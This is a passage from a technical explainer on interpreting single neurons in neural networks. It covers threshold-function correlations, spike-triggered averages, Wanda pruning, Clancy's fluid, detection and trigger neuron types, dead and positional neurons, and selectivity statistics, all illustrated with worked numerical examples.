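In OR, turning on a second input has no effect once the first is on, so the two are substitutes. In AND, neither input has any effect unless the other is on. Majority falls between them only on average, because any two of its three inputs act like OR when the third is on and like AND when it is off.

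One neuron can combine several of these relations. A neuron with weights of 2, 1 and 1 and a threshold of 1 fires when x₁ is on together with at least one of x₂ and x₃. Its mean is −1/4 and its correlations are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4. The formula for the firing probability with x₁ off gives (1 − 1/4 − 3/4)/2 = 0, so x₁ is required. The other two inputs are substitutes, since either is enough when x₁ is on. x₁ has twice the weight of x₂ but three times the influence.

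### Uneven and linked inputs

All of these numbers are for inputs that are on half the time and independent of one another. Neither condition is likely to hold inside a trained network, where many features are rare and some occur together.

An input's influence can change a lot with how often the inputs are on. *On Boolean PCSPs with Polynomial Threshold Polymorphisms* (2025) uses a version of influence in which each input is on with some probability p. When p is 0.1, the influence of an input in our three neurons is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for AND, 0.18 for majority, and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for OR. The influences for AND and OR were equal when p was 0.5, but at 0.1 they differ by a factor of 81, even though the weights and thresholds are the same.

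Correlations between inputs cause a different problem, because an input can then correlate with the output without affecting it. In Keller and Klein's example, the output equals x₁, and x₂ has no influence. But if x₂ matches x₁ on 90% of the data, it also matches the output on 90% of the data, so its correlation with the output is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A researcher who took this correlation for influence would wrongly conclude that the neuron depends heavily on x₂.

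A weaker form of Chow's theorem still holds for averages over any dataset, as long as we compute them for f and g on the same data. The proof then shows that f and g agree on every combination of inputs that occurs in the data, though they may differ on others.

Some kinds of dependence between inputs barely change a threshold neuron's mean output. Diakonikolas, Gopalan and colleagues (2018), in *Bounded Independence Fools Halfspaces*, studied inputs where any k of them behave like independent fair coin flips but larger groups may be dependent. They proved that the neuron's mean output stays within ε of its value under full independence if k is at least a constant times log²(1/ε)/ε². The required k doesn't grow with the number of inputs. The result is useful for random number generators, which motivated the work, but less so for neural networks, where even pairs of inputs are often dependent.

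### Functions that correlations miss

For functions other than threshold functions, the mean and correlations may carry no information. De and colleagues give the example of parity functions, whose output depends on whether an even or odd number of inputs are on. With two or more inputs, a parity function's mean and correlations are all zero. Yet flipping any input always changes the output, so every influence is 1.

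Gated neurons can behave this way. Suppose the gate of a SwiGLU neuron reads only x₁ and its other reading vector reads only x₂, both with a weight of 1. Swish(1) is 0.73 and Swish(−1) is −0.27, which gives these activations:

| x₁ | x₂ | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.73 |
| −1 | 1 | −0.27 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.27 |

The activation is a parity function, positive when the inputs match and negative when they differ. Flipping x₁ always reverses the activation's sign, but the average product of x₁ and the activation is exactly zero, so a researcher who screened inputs by correlation would wrongly discard x₁.

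Correlations between the output and products of inputs can provide the missing information. A polynomial threshold function of degree d replaces the weighted sum that is compared with a threshold by a polynomial whose terms each multiply at most d inputs. Diakonikolas and Kane (2018) state in *Degree-d Chow Parameters Robustly Determine Degree-d PTFs (and Algorithmic Applications)* that the correlations between the output and all products of up to d inputs determine such a function uniquely. This covers gated neurons with binary inputs. Swish(g) always has the same sign as g, so the sign of a SwiGLU neuron's activation is the sign of (w_gate·x)(w_in·x), a polynomial of degree 2. This takes many measurements, since a neuron with 1,024 inputs has 523,776 pairs of inputs.

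### From the numbers back to the weights

Chow proved that the mean and correlations determine a threshold function, but his proof gives no method for finding the function's weights. According to O'Donnell and Servedio, electrical engineers worked on this problem in the 1960s because they wanted to build circuits from threshold units. The engineers tried various heuristics and compiled lookup tables for functions of up to eight inputs. Designers of voting systems face the same problem when they look for voting weights that give each member a chosen influence.

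Exact recovery is probably infeasible for large n. Even checking a proposed answer requires counting the input combinations on which a threshold neuron fires, and nobody has an efficient exact method for doing that. *Reconstructing weighted voting schemes from partial information about their power indices* (2020) cites a proof that exact reconstruction is intractable. However, De and colleagues found an algorithm that produces a threshold function close to the original, and for a fixed accuracy its running time grows only slightly faster than n².

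This matters less for artificial neurons, because researchers can read the weights directly. They instead need to get the mean and correlations from the weights, and random sampling does this well enough. With 10,000 random input combinations, the typical error in each estimate is at most 0.01. That is accurate enough for our three-input neurons, but not for the majority neuron with 1,025 inputs, whose correlations are only about 0.025. A million combinations would reduce the typical error to at most 0.001.

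### Spike-triggered averages

Neuroscientists can't read the weights of a biological neuron, so they estimate them from its responses. In a typical experiment, they show an animal a rapid sequence of random patterns, record when the neuron fires (or "spikes"), and average the patterns that came just before each spike to get the spike-triggered average. If bright pixels in one corner make the neuron more likely to fire, that corner is brighter in the spike-triggered average than in the average of all the patterns shown.

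The method is close to Chow's theorem. O'Donnell and Servedio state the theorem using the number of input combinations that make the neuron fire and the average of those combinations, which they call the "center of mass". For a neuron with binary inputs, that average is the spike-triggered average. With three inputs coded as ±1, it is 1 for each input of AND, 1/2 for majority and 1/7 for OR.

Real-valued inputs need an extra assumption. Suppose the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in every direction) with mean zero, and the neuron applies some function to a single weighted sum. Then

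spike-triggered average = constant × C·w

where C is the covariance matrix, which records how much each input varies and how strongly each pair varies together. If the inputs are independent and vary equally, C·w points in the same direction as w, and the average shows the weights up to a constant. Otherwise the average blends each weight with the weights of linked inputs, and we have to multiply it by the inverse of C to undo the blending.

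If a neuron has weights of 1 and 0 on two inputs with variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.8, its spike-triggered average is proportional to (1, 0.8). The second input therefore appears to matter almost as much as the first, even though its weight is 0. Multiplying the average by the inverse of the covariance matrix C gives a vector proportional to the true weights, (1, 0).

The correction is sensitive to measurement noise when inputs are nearly identical. With a covariance of 0.99, the spike-triggered average is proportional to (1, 0.99). If noise changes this to (1, 1), the corrected weights are (0.50, 0.50) instead of (1, 0), so an error of 0.01 splits the weight evenly between an input the neuron uses and one it doesn't. More data reduces the noise but can't separate the effects of two inputs that are always equal.

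In an artificial network, the weights on a neuron's immediate inputs are available, so spike-triggered averages are more useful for distant inputs. For example, a researcher could take the pixel-by-pixel average of all images that activate a neuron ten layers up. But that neuron does not apply one function to a single weighted sum of pixels, so the average may miss much of what activates it, just as correlations between individual inputs and the output miss parity.

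### Weight size against weight times activity

Pruning by weight size can remove a small weight on a very active input, a risk already noted for sparse training. If a neuron has weights of 0.1 and 1 on inputs typically around 50 and 1, the small weight contributes about 5 to the sum and the large one about 1. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, tested whether this matters in practice. They expected it to, because earlier work had found that a few entries in the internal vectors of large language models are about 100 times larger than the rest.

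Their method, Wanda, scores each weight by multiplying its size by the overall size of its input:

score = |w| × √(sum of the input's squared values over a sample of text)

LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, has a perplexity of 5.68 with all its weights intact. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave the model as uncertain as it is, so lower is better. Without retraining, removing the smallest half of the weights raised perplexity to 17.29, while removing the half with the lowest Wanda scores raised it only to 7.26.

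This comparison changes two things at once, because Wanda also ranks weights within each neuron instead of across a whole layer. Sun and colleagues therefore tested the scores with the same groupings. (They count every output of a weight matrix as a neuron.)

| Weights ranked against | Weight size | Weight size × activity |
|---|---|---|
| All others in the layer | 17.29 | 7.95 |
| Others entering the same neuron | 13.41 | 7.26 |
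| Others leaving the same input | 8.86 | 8.86 |

Multiplying by activity makes a large difference in the first two rows. It makes none in the last row, because weights that leave the same input share the same activity, so their order doesn't change. Weight size works fairly well in that row (8.86), where we never compare weights on inputs of different scales. This suggests that differences in scale caused most of its poor results in the other rows.

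The gap between pruning by weight size and pruning with Wanda was smaller in larger models. In LLaMA-65B, perplexity rose from 3.56 to 5.90 with weight size and to 4.57 with Wanda. Wanda also needs little data. The main experiments used 128 passages of text, but with a single passage Wanda still reached a perplexity of 7.66 on LLaMA-7B.

Correcting for linked inputs helped surprisingly little. SparseGPT, an earlier pruning method, scores weights using the inverse of a matrix that records how the inputs vary together, much like the covariance correction for spike-triggered averages. Wanda uses only the diagonal of that matrix, which holds the size of each input by itself. When Sun and colleagues ranked weights within each neuron, the SparseGPT score gave a perplexity of 7.41, slightly worse than Wanda's 7.26. Links between inputs can still matter. When they removed 70% of the weights, adjusting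 the remaining ones to compensate reduced Wanda's perplexity from 84.50 to 29.65.

Perplexity tests whether a score picks out weights that a model can do without, which differs slightly from measuring how much an input changes a neuron's output. An input that is always 50 gets a high Wanda score. That is right for pruning, because removing its weight would shift every sum and could harm the model. But the input never varies, so it doesn't change the output from one example to the next. To measure that kind of change, we would use the input's standard deviation instead, as for the effective number of inputs.

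Later papers often refer to Wanda's score. *MaZO* (2025) describes it as one of several weight scores for fine-tuning, and *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) discusses it as a way of compressing models that researchers then try to interpret. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), which is about compressing a Polish language model, describes it as clearly better than weight size alone.

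## Which inputs are active together, and how often the neuron fires

An input's influence can change greatly with how often the other inputs are on. Clancy's remaining two measurements show, on real data, which inputs are active together and how often the neuron fires compared with its inputs.

### Clancy's procedure

Clancy imagines a neuron in an image network that responds to both cars and cat legs. The two rarely appear at the same spot in a picture, so one neuron can respond to both without much confusion. Suppose this neuron has four inputs, which detect wheels, car windows, paws and fur. Each input is 0 or 1, every weight is 1 and the bias is −1.5, so the neuron fires when at least two inputs are on. Suppose also that 1,000 image patches contain these combinations:

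| Inputs on | Patches | Neuron fires |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel and window | 60 | yes |
| Paw and fur | 40 | yes |
| Wheel only | 40 | no |
| Window only | 20 | no |
| Paw only | 10 | no |
| Fur only | 30 | no |
| None | 800 | no |

The procedure then has six steps:

1. Find every example on which the neuron is active, meaning that its activation is above a chosen threshold. Here there are 100.
2. Record which inputs are active on those examples. An input counts as active if the earlier neuron that supplies it is above its own threshold. The share of activations on which an input is active is its "situational frequency", which is 60% for wheels and windows and 40% for paws and fur.
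3. Use cluster analysis to group the inputs that tend to be active together. This gives a car group and a cat group.
4. Estimate each input's contribution within its group by multiplying its average value by its weight. Each input contributes 1, which is less than the 1.5 needed to overcome the bias, so no input can activate the neuron alone.
5. Look at the neurons in the next layer. If some respond to the neuron only when the car group activates it, the two groups probably have different meanings. If the same neurons respond in both cases, the groups are two routes to one meaning.
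6. Compare how often each group activates the neuron with the average frequency of the inputs in that group.

In the last step, the wheel input is active in 10% of patches and the window input in 8%, an average of 9%, and together they activate the neuron in 6%. For the cat group, the inputs average 6% and activate the neuron in 4%. In both groups, the neuron fires less often than its inputs are active on average. Without the grouping, we would have compared the 7.5% average over all four inputs with the neuron's overall rate of 10%, and concluded that the neuron fires more often than its inputs.

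Step 5 is the hardest to carry out. Clancy notes that another input with a negative weight can hide a later neuron's response, and that the network may not distinguish the two meanings until several layers later. Clancy hopes this delay is rare, but it may not be in a transformer, where every later layer reads from the same residual stream and the distinction need not appear in the next layer. As a fallback, Clancy guesses that a group of cooperating inputs is more likely to have its own meaning than a single input, and that few neurons will combine more than two or three meanings. Clancy notes that the second of these guesses needs testing.

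Another problem is that Step 2 is supposed to find inputs that significantly affect the neuron, but it only checks whether the earlier neuron is active. An input that is always on but has a weight of zero would get a situational frequency of 100%. Counting an input only when its weight times its value is large would fix this.

### Fluid, detection and trigger neurons

To get from these measurements to types of neuron, Clancy reduces each one to its extremes. Inputs occur together or separately, each has a low or high impact on the output, and the neuron fires more often than its inputs, equally often or less often. Of the 12 possible combinations, Clancy keeps four and groups them into three types:

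| Type | Inputs occur | Impact of each input | Frequency from input to output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid 1 | together | low | same |
| Fluid 2 | together | high | same |
| Detection | together | low | falls |
| Trigger | separately | high | rises |

The essay's summary of the trigger type has an error. It lists the frequency as increasing but adds in brackets that the output is significant less often than the inputs. The frequency must increase because, as the essay explains elsewhere, any one of several separate inputs can activate the neuron.

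Clancy matches each type to a likely role. A fluid neuron passes on a continuous quantity. Many of them together could convert the position of a flying ball into the hand position needed to catch it. A detection neuron recognises a combination, such as the curves that make up a circle. A trigger neuron merges alternatives, so it can respond to a dog's head facing any direction, or start the same behaviour, such as running, in many different situations.

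These roles are hypotheses. Clancy expects neurons to start out fluid and move towards the other types during training, mostly without reaching the extremes. Clancy also predicts more detection neurons in the part of a network that recognises its input than in the part that produces its response. Testing this would require a way to tell where one part ends and the other begins.

### Ten inputs and three thresholds

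To check how the types relate to frequency, we can use a neuron with ten independent inputs, each on 10% of the time. The probability that no inputs are on is 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349. The probability that exactly one is on is 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ = 0.387, and the probability that exactly two are on is 45 × 0.1² × 0.9⁸ = 0.194. A neuron that needs at least one input on therefore fires 65% of the time, one that needs at least two fires 26%, and one that needs at least three fires 7%.

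The results are very different if the inputs are always on together, or if exactly one is on at any time:

| Inputs needed | Independent | Always together | One at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 10% | 100% |
| 2 | 26% | 10% | 0% |
| 3 | 7% | 10% | 0% |

The middle column fits the fluid type, since the output frequency matches the input frequency at every threshold. The top right entry is a perfect trigger neuron. But no entry is a pure detection neuron, because if the inputs always occur together, the neuron can't fire less often than they do unless it never fires at all. A detection neuron needs inputs that sometimes occur without each other, like the wheels and windows in the earlier example.

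The column for independent inputs contains another case that the types don't cover. The neuron that needs two inputs active at once fires more than two and a half times as often as its average input, even though no single input can trigger it. With enough independent inputs, a neuron can need several active at once and still fire more often than any one of them.

Clancy's second step looks only at examples on which the neuron fires, which can also distort the grouping. Each of the ten independent inputs is on 10% of the time overall. Among the examples that activate the neuron, each is on 15% of the time if the neuron needs one input, 23% if it needs two, and 32% if it needs three. If the neuron needs all ten, every input is on in all of these examples, so the inputs appear to belong together although they are independent. The grouping then partly reflects the neuron's threshold. Counting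 how often inputs occur together over all the data would avoid this.

### Why the change says more than the frequency

A neuron's activation frequency alone doesn't show whether it narrows its inputs down or merges them. These three neurons all fire 10% of the time:

| The neuron fires when | Frequency of each input | Frequency of the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| both of two independent inputs are on | 31.6% | 10% |
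| its only input is on | 10% | 10% |
| either of two independent inputs is on | 5.1% | 10% |

We can distinguish these neurons by comparing how often each one fires with how often its inputs are active. The neuron that needs both inputs fires less often than its inputs are active, the copy fires equally often, and the neuron that needs only one of two fires more often.

A plain average of the input frequencies can be misleading. Suppose one of a neuron's ten inputs is on 55% of the time and the others 5% each, for an average of 10%. If the neuron copies the common input and gives the others weights close to zero, it fires 55% of the time and looks like a strong trigger neuron. This error is likely in dense layers, where a neuron may depend on only a few of its inputs. Weighting each input's frequency by its contribution raises the average to about 55%, which matches the neuron's firing rate,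 so it no longer looks like a trigger neuron.

### Inhibition and bias

Clancy leaves out inhibitory inputs to keep the scheme simple, but they can make a neuron's firing frequency misleading. Suppose a neuron fires when x₁ is on and x₂ is off. If x₁ is on half the time and x₂ a quarter of the time, independently, the neuron fires on 0.5 × 0.75 = 37.5% of examples. The average of the input frequencies is also 37.5%, so the neuron looks fluid even though it computes a yes-or-no rule.

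A positive bias causes a more serious problem. For example, a neuron might have a bias of 0.5 and ten independent inputs, each on 10% of the time with a weight of −1. It fires only when every input is off, which happens 35% of the time. Like a trigger neuron, it fires more often than any of its inputs, but no input ever triggers it. Clancy's second step would record a situational frequency of zero for all ten inputs, because none is ever on when the neuron fires, and there would be nothing to group. To find these inputs, we would also have to look at examples where the neuron doesn't fire.

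### Choosing a threshold

All of these frequencies depend on the threshold for counting an input or neuron as active, and Clancy acknowledges that setting it is a significant problem. Suppose a neuron has one input, a weight of 0.5 and no bias. If the input is 0.6, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6 on four examples, the neuron's activations are 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. With a threshold of 0.5 for both, the input is active on all four examples and the neuron on only two. This makes the neuron look as if it detects something, although it only scales its input.

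A ReLU neuron's activation is exactly zero on many examples, so zero is a natural threshold for counting the neuron as firing. Rescaling the neuron doesn't change which activations are above zero. When the pre-activation is negative on an example, that example also doesn't change the neuron's incoming weights during training, because a small change in those weights has no effect on the output.

In *Experimental study of the neuron-level mechanisms emerging from backpropagation*, Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2019) trained a small network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons to classify handwritten digits. Throughout training, they recorded whether increasing a neuron's activation would raise or lower the network's error on each of 30,000 examples. For most examples, the direction of the effect never changed. Each neuron they looked at had two roughly equal groups of examples, one where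 higher activation would lower the error and one where it would raise it, and training moved the neuron's activations on the two groups apart.

The neurons didn't separate the groups completely. In a ReLU neuron, examples above zero ended up in the correct group much more often than those below. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer suggest that each ReLU neuron specialises in the examples that activate it, while other neurons handle the rest. If so, activation frequency at a threshold of zero measures how much of the data a neuron has specialised in. *An experimental study of the neuron-level mechanisms emerging during backpropagation-based training*, a summary by their research group, ISPGroup, also proposes that the number of examples that activate each neuron affects how complex a function the whole network can represent, a belief the group was still investigating.

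Most recent language models don't use ReLU, and smooth functions such as Swish have no obvious cutoff. The four SwiGLU activations worked out at the start were 2.64, −2.64, −0.40 and −0.05. How often that neuron was active depends entirely on the definition:

| Definition of "active" | Share of the four examples |
|---|---|
| Activation above 0 | 25% |
| Gate reading above 0 | 50% |
| Size of activation above 0.1 | 75% |
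| Activation not exactly 0 | 100% |

None of these ways of counting is wrong, but a firing frequency is hard to interpret unless the researcher states which one they used. Counting positive activations is the hardest to defend for a gated neuron, because the sign of its activation means little without w_out.

Applying a threshold also discards any differences among the activations above it. *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, which examined several kinds of language model, found that a neuron's activations for different concepts often cluster around different values and overlap little. If a neuron is usually near 1 for one concept and near 3 for another, a threshold of 0.5 counts it as active for both.

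### Dead neurons

A neuron's activation frequency is most informative when it is zero. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) measured this frequency in OPT, Meta's family of language models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so they could count a neuron as active whenever its output was above zero.

"Neurons in Large Language Models: Dead, N-gram, Positional" measured how often neurons activate in the OPT language models, using more than 20 million tokens from sources including Wikipedia, computer code, legal texts and mathematics problems. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of the neurons were "dead", meaning they never activated on this data. Almost all dead neurons were in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them. The other neurons in those early layers also fired less often than neurons in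 later layers.

A neuron that is silent on 20 million tokens may still fire on other text. If tokens were independent, a neuron that fires on one token in 10 million would have a 14% chance of never firing in such a sample. The chance falls to 5% for a neuron that fires on about one token in 6.7 million. Tokens from the same document are far from independent, so a neuron that responds to one rare subject could fire more often than this and still look dead. Voita and colleagues mention that their silent neurons might be unable to activate or might respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample.

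They prefer an explanation that covers both. Early layers deal mostly with words and short phrases, and there are few enough of these that a large model can dedicate neurons to particular ones. Later layers represent far more concepts than they have neurons, so each neuron must help represent many of them and fires more often. This explanation fits the pattern across layers, but the frequencies alone can't confirm it.

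The inputs that activate the living neurons provide better support. In the 66-billion-parameter model, Voita and colleagues found 5,351 neurons that each detect one to five tokens, usually forms of one word, such as "weather" with and without a capital letter. To qualify, a neuron had to fire on at least 95% of the occurrences of its tokens, and those tokens had to account for at least 95% of its activations. Such a neuron fires about as often as its tokens appear in the text. A detector for "he" fires far more often than one for "weather", even though both follow the same kind of rule. Activation frequency therefore depends partly on the data, and it would change if the same model were run on weather reports.

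### Breaking a frequency down by condition

We can learn more by measuring how a neuron's frequency varies with some condition. While looking for dead neurons, Voita and colleagues noticed some that fired only on the first few tokens of a text, whatever it was about. They then searched for more neurons that respond to position, using a formula that compares a neuron's frequency fₚ at each position p with its overall frequency f:

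I = average over positions of [fₚ · log(fₚ/f) + (1 − fₚ) · log((1 − fₚ)/(1 − f))]

This is the mutual information between the neuron's activity and the position. It is zero if the neuron fires equally often at every position. A neuron that always fires in the first half of a text and never in the second has a frequency of 50%, and so does a neuron that fires on a random half of all tokens. With natural logarithms, I is 0.69 for the neuron tied to the first half and 0 for the random one.

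Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as positional if the mutual information between its activation and the token's position was above 0.05. In the second layer of the smallest model, they found ten positional neurons that each fired in certain ranges of positions and together covered the whole text. This pattern can't be seen from how often each neuron fires overall.

The overall frequency is also ambiguous in mixture-of-experts models. In these models, a layer contains many separate blocks of neurons, called experts, and a small component called a router sends each token to only a few of them. If an expert receives 5% of tokens and one of its neurons is active on 40% of those, the neuron's frequency is 40% within the expert but 2% overall, mostly because the router sends the expert so few tokens.

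*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) compares mixture-of-experts models with dense ones and describes neurons in dense models as firing on almost all tokens. This is nearly the opposite of what Voita and colleagues found in the early layers of OPT, but the two claims aren't directly comparable because the models differ and the definitions of "firing" may too. Neurons inside experts were less polysemantic than neurons in dense models, which the paper attributes to the router sending each expert only a limited, related set of tokens. For this reason, it recommends studying whole experts instead of single neurons. Researchers who measure single neurons in mixture-of-experts models should report how often each neuron fires on the tokens its expert receives, as well as on all tokens.

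### Splitting a neuron by the inputs that drive it

*PURE* (2024) implements a different form of Clancy's idea of grouping inputs. Its method splits a polysemantic neuron in an image network into several "virtual" neurons, one for each set of earlier neurons that drives it.

The method starts with the images that activate the neuron most strongly. For each image, it works backwards from the neuron to estimate how much every neuron in an earlier layer contributed to the activation. It then groups images with similar patterns of contributions using k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. In one example, a neuron responded to both hairy dogs and mazes, and the method separated the two because different earlier neurons contributed to each response.

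Contributions include the weights, so an active input with a near-zero weight has little effect on the result, whereas it could affect Clancy's second step. *PURE* also groups the examples first and then identifies the inputs for each group, so one input can belong to several groups. But k-means requires the number of clusters to be set in advance, and it will split a neuron even if the neuron has only one meaning. The analysis also leaves out images that activate the neuron only moderately, though they may be far more common.

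*DUNE* (2026) goes further by changing the network's weights. It replaces a neuron with several subunits, one for each concept, whose incoming weights add up to the original weights. If an input clearly matters more for one concept, that concept's subunit gets the input's whole weight. Otherwise, the subunits share the weight equally.

Suppose the neuron for dogs and mazes has weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.6 on three inputs. The first input matters only for dogs, the second only for mazes, and the third for both. The dog subunit gets weights of 1, 0 and 0.3, and the maze subunit gets 0, 0.8 and 0.3. The two weighted sums always add up to the original one, so the split doesn't change what the network computes.

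This only works if we add the subunits before applying the nonlinearity. If the bias of −0.5 is split equally between them and only the first input is on, the dog subunit's pre-activation is 0.75 and the maze subunit's is −0.25. These add up to 0.5, the original neuron's pre-activation. Applying ReLU to each subunit before adding would give 0.75.

### Whether separate inputs mean separate concepts

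*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) instead clusters the texts that activate a neuron in a language model by their meaning. This can give different groups from clustering by inputs. For example, a neuron that fires for every sense of "bank", like those studied in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, may be driven by the same set of inputs each time. Clustering by inputs would then keep together examples that clustering by meaning would separate.

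A neuron's inputs can also fall into separate groups that serve a single concept. A reader's comment on the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the hypothetical example of a unit that tracks entropy, a physical measure of disorder. The unit's activation goes up when a system gets warmer and also when two gases mix, so someone who had never heard of entropy would conclude that the unit is polysemantic. Its inputs might well fall into two groups, one for heat and one for mixing.

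Even with familiar concepts, the answer depends on how finely we divide them. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to cats and dogs, which has one meaning if we think in terms of mammals and two if we think in terms of species. Clancy included step 5 because of this difficulty. If later neurons respond in the same way to cats and dogs, the network doesn't distinguish between them at that point. Clustering the inputs can't settle the question, so the look-ahead is worth attempting despite its problems.

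### Weighting connections by joint activity

Knowing which neurons are active together also helps with virtual weights, which can be large even between neurons that never interact on real data. A simple correction is to multiply the virtual weight by how active the earlier neuron is when the later one fires:

weighted strength = virtual weight × average activation of the earlier neuron while the later neuron is active

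Suppose two earlier neurons, A and B, have virtual weights of 2 and 0.5 to the same later neuron, and both have an activation of 1 when they are on. If A is on in 1% of the cases in which the later neuron fires and B is on in 80%, their weighted strengths are 0.02 and 0.4. A's weighted strength is a twentieth of B's, even though its virtual weight is four times as large. If A were never on when the later neuron fired, its weighted strength would be zero.

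This is safer than using joint activity alone, because an earlier neuron that merely tends to be active at the same time has a virtual weight near zero and gets a low score. However, it covers only the direct connection, not effects that pass through the layers in between. It also misses complete inhibition. If A silences the later neuron whenever A is active, the two are never active together, so a strong negative connection gets a strength of zero. Averaging over the whole dataset can also hide a connection that is rarely active but decisive when it is.

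Researchers can instead trace a particular output by estimating how much each neuron contributed to it on that example. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a method for this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. It uses gradients, which measure how much the output would change if an activation changed slightly. They also found that neurons are as sparse a basis for describing a model as the directions found by sparse autoencoders, which weakens the case for avoiding neurons.

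*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) instead breaks the model's weights into learned components that needn't line up with neurons. It argues that circuits made of whole neurons may include polysemantic ones, which make the circuits harder to interpret than necessary. It also acknowledges evidence that polysemantic neurons are less of a problem than researchers once thought.

Weighting a connection by how often its input is active can mislead when the neuron is polysemantic, as with the neuron for cars and cat legs. Its wheel input has a weight of 1 and is on in 60% of the neuron's activations, so the weighted strength is 0.6. The neuron receives 1 from this input when a car activates it and 0 when a cat does, and 0.6 is the average. Calculating the strength separately for each group of inputs gives the correct value for each.

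## Which data a neuron responds to

Researchers can also compare a neuron's activation directly with the text or images that enter the network, ignoring the layers in between. The result is easier to interpret, because a person can understand a sentence but not a list of 1,024 input values.

### Strongest-activating examples

The simplest way to find out which data a neuron responds to is to look for what its highest-activating examples have in common. This is easy, but it covers very little of what the neuron does.

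Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how little in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They set one neuron (here, a whole filter) at a time to zero and recorded how much the network's accuracy and error changed on each image in a test set. They then calculated how much of a neuron's total effect came from the images that activated it most strongly:

| Images included | Average share of a neuron's effect |
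|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% |

The top 15 images each had more than eight times the average effect, but together they accounted for almost none of the total effect. One published method for describing neurons uses only those 15 images.

A neuron can also respond weakly to a different kind of input from the one that activates it most. One neuron in the last group of layers responded most strongly to snow and skiing, and less strongly to dog-like animals. Anyone who looked only at its top images would have concluded that it detects snow and missed its response to the animals.

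The top examples also depend on the dataset. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reports this for BERT, an early language model from Google. A "neuron" here is one of the 768 numbers in the vector that BERT's final layer produces for a sentence. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about what a song meant. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date, and those from novels described someone taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

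A pattern in a neuron's strongest examples is weak evidence that the neuron itself has a special role, even when the pattern looks convincing, as it does in each of these lists. Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look at sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that activated a neuron most strongly, 82% of the sets that scored highest on a random mixture of all 768 numbers, and 14% of the sets of random sentences.

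Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how BERT represents sentences as vectors. Similar sentences have similar vectors, and each dataset occupies its own region of the space. The sentences furthest in any direction are therefore often close to one another, so they tend to have something in common.

Drawing examples from more varied text reduces the problem. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used the Pile, a large collection of different kinds of text, and each neuron's top examples came from at least two parts of the collection. According to the paper, the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its highest activations in only one kind of text.

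### The class selectivity index

If the examples have labels, we can use all of them instead of only the top few. The class selectivity index compares a neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most, μ_max, with its average over the remaining classes, μ_rest:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) applies this index to image networks. It first averages a filter's activations over all positions in an image, then over all test images of each class. The index is 0 if the average is the same for every class and 1 if the neuron responds to only one class.

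Suppose a neuron has an average activation of 2 on cats and 0.5 on the other classes. Its selectivity index is (2 − 0.5)/(2 + 0.5), or 0.6. Doubling every activation doesn't change the index, but adding 1 to every activation lowers it to (3 − 1.5)/(3 + 1.5), or 0.33, even though the gap between cats and the other classes is the same.

Here are some other cases with ten classes:

| Average activations | Selectivity |
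|---|---|
| 1 for one class, 0 for the others | 1 |
| 0.01 for one class, 0 for the others | 1 |
| 1 for five classes, 0 for the other five | 0.38 |
| 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 | 0.33 |
| 1 for every class | 0 |

A neuron with an average activation of 0.01 for its class might respond to only one in every 100 images of that class, but it still gets a perfect selectivity index. The neuron that separates five classes from the other five gets a low index, as does the one with a different average for every class. *Selectivity considered harmful* acknowledges that the index is low for a neuron with some information about many classes.

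The index also assumes that activations are never negative, which is true of ReLU but not of Swish. If the averages are 1 and −0.2, the formula gives 1.2/0.8, or 1.5, which is outside its intended range.

Some papers use the same name for a different measurement. The "class selectivity index" in *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) uses only the labels of the images that activate a neuron most strongly. A neuron whose activation averages 1 on cats and 0.8 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.11 by the formula above. If the images that activate it most strongly all show cats, the 2017 index would be 1, the maximum.

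A high selectivity index doesn't show that the network needs the neuron. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* that selectivity was a poor predictor of a neuron's importance to the task.

### Skew and kurtosis

Other statistics need no labels because they describe only the shape of a neuron's distribution of values. If the pre-activation z has mean μ and standard deviation σ over a dataset, then

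skew = average of (z − μ)³ / σ³

kurtosis = average of (z − μ)⁴ / σ⁴

Skew is positive when the distribution has a long tail of high values and negative when it has a long tail of low ones. Kurtosis is high when there are rare, extreme values in either direction. A Gaussian distribution has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. Researchers measure both on the pre-activation because cutting off negative values, as ReLU does, would skew even a Gaussian distribution.

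Suppose a neuron's pre-activation has only two possible values, and it takes the higher one when some feature is present:

| How often the feature is present | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| 1% | 9.8 | 98 |
| 99% | −9.8 | 98 |

We would therefore expect a neuron that detects something rare to have high skew and kurtosis. In this simple case, however, both follow from how often the feature is present, so they give no information beyond the activation frequency.

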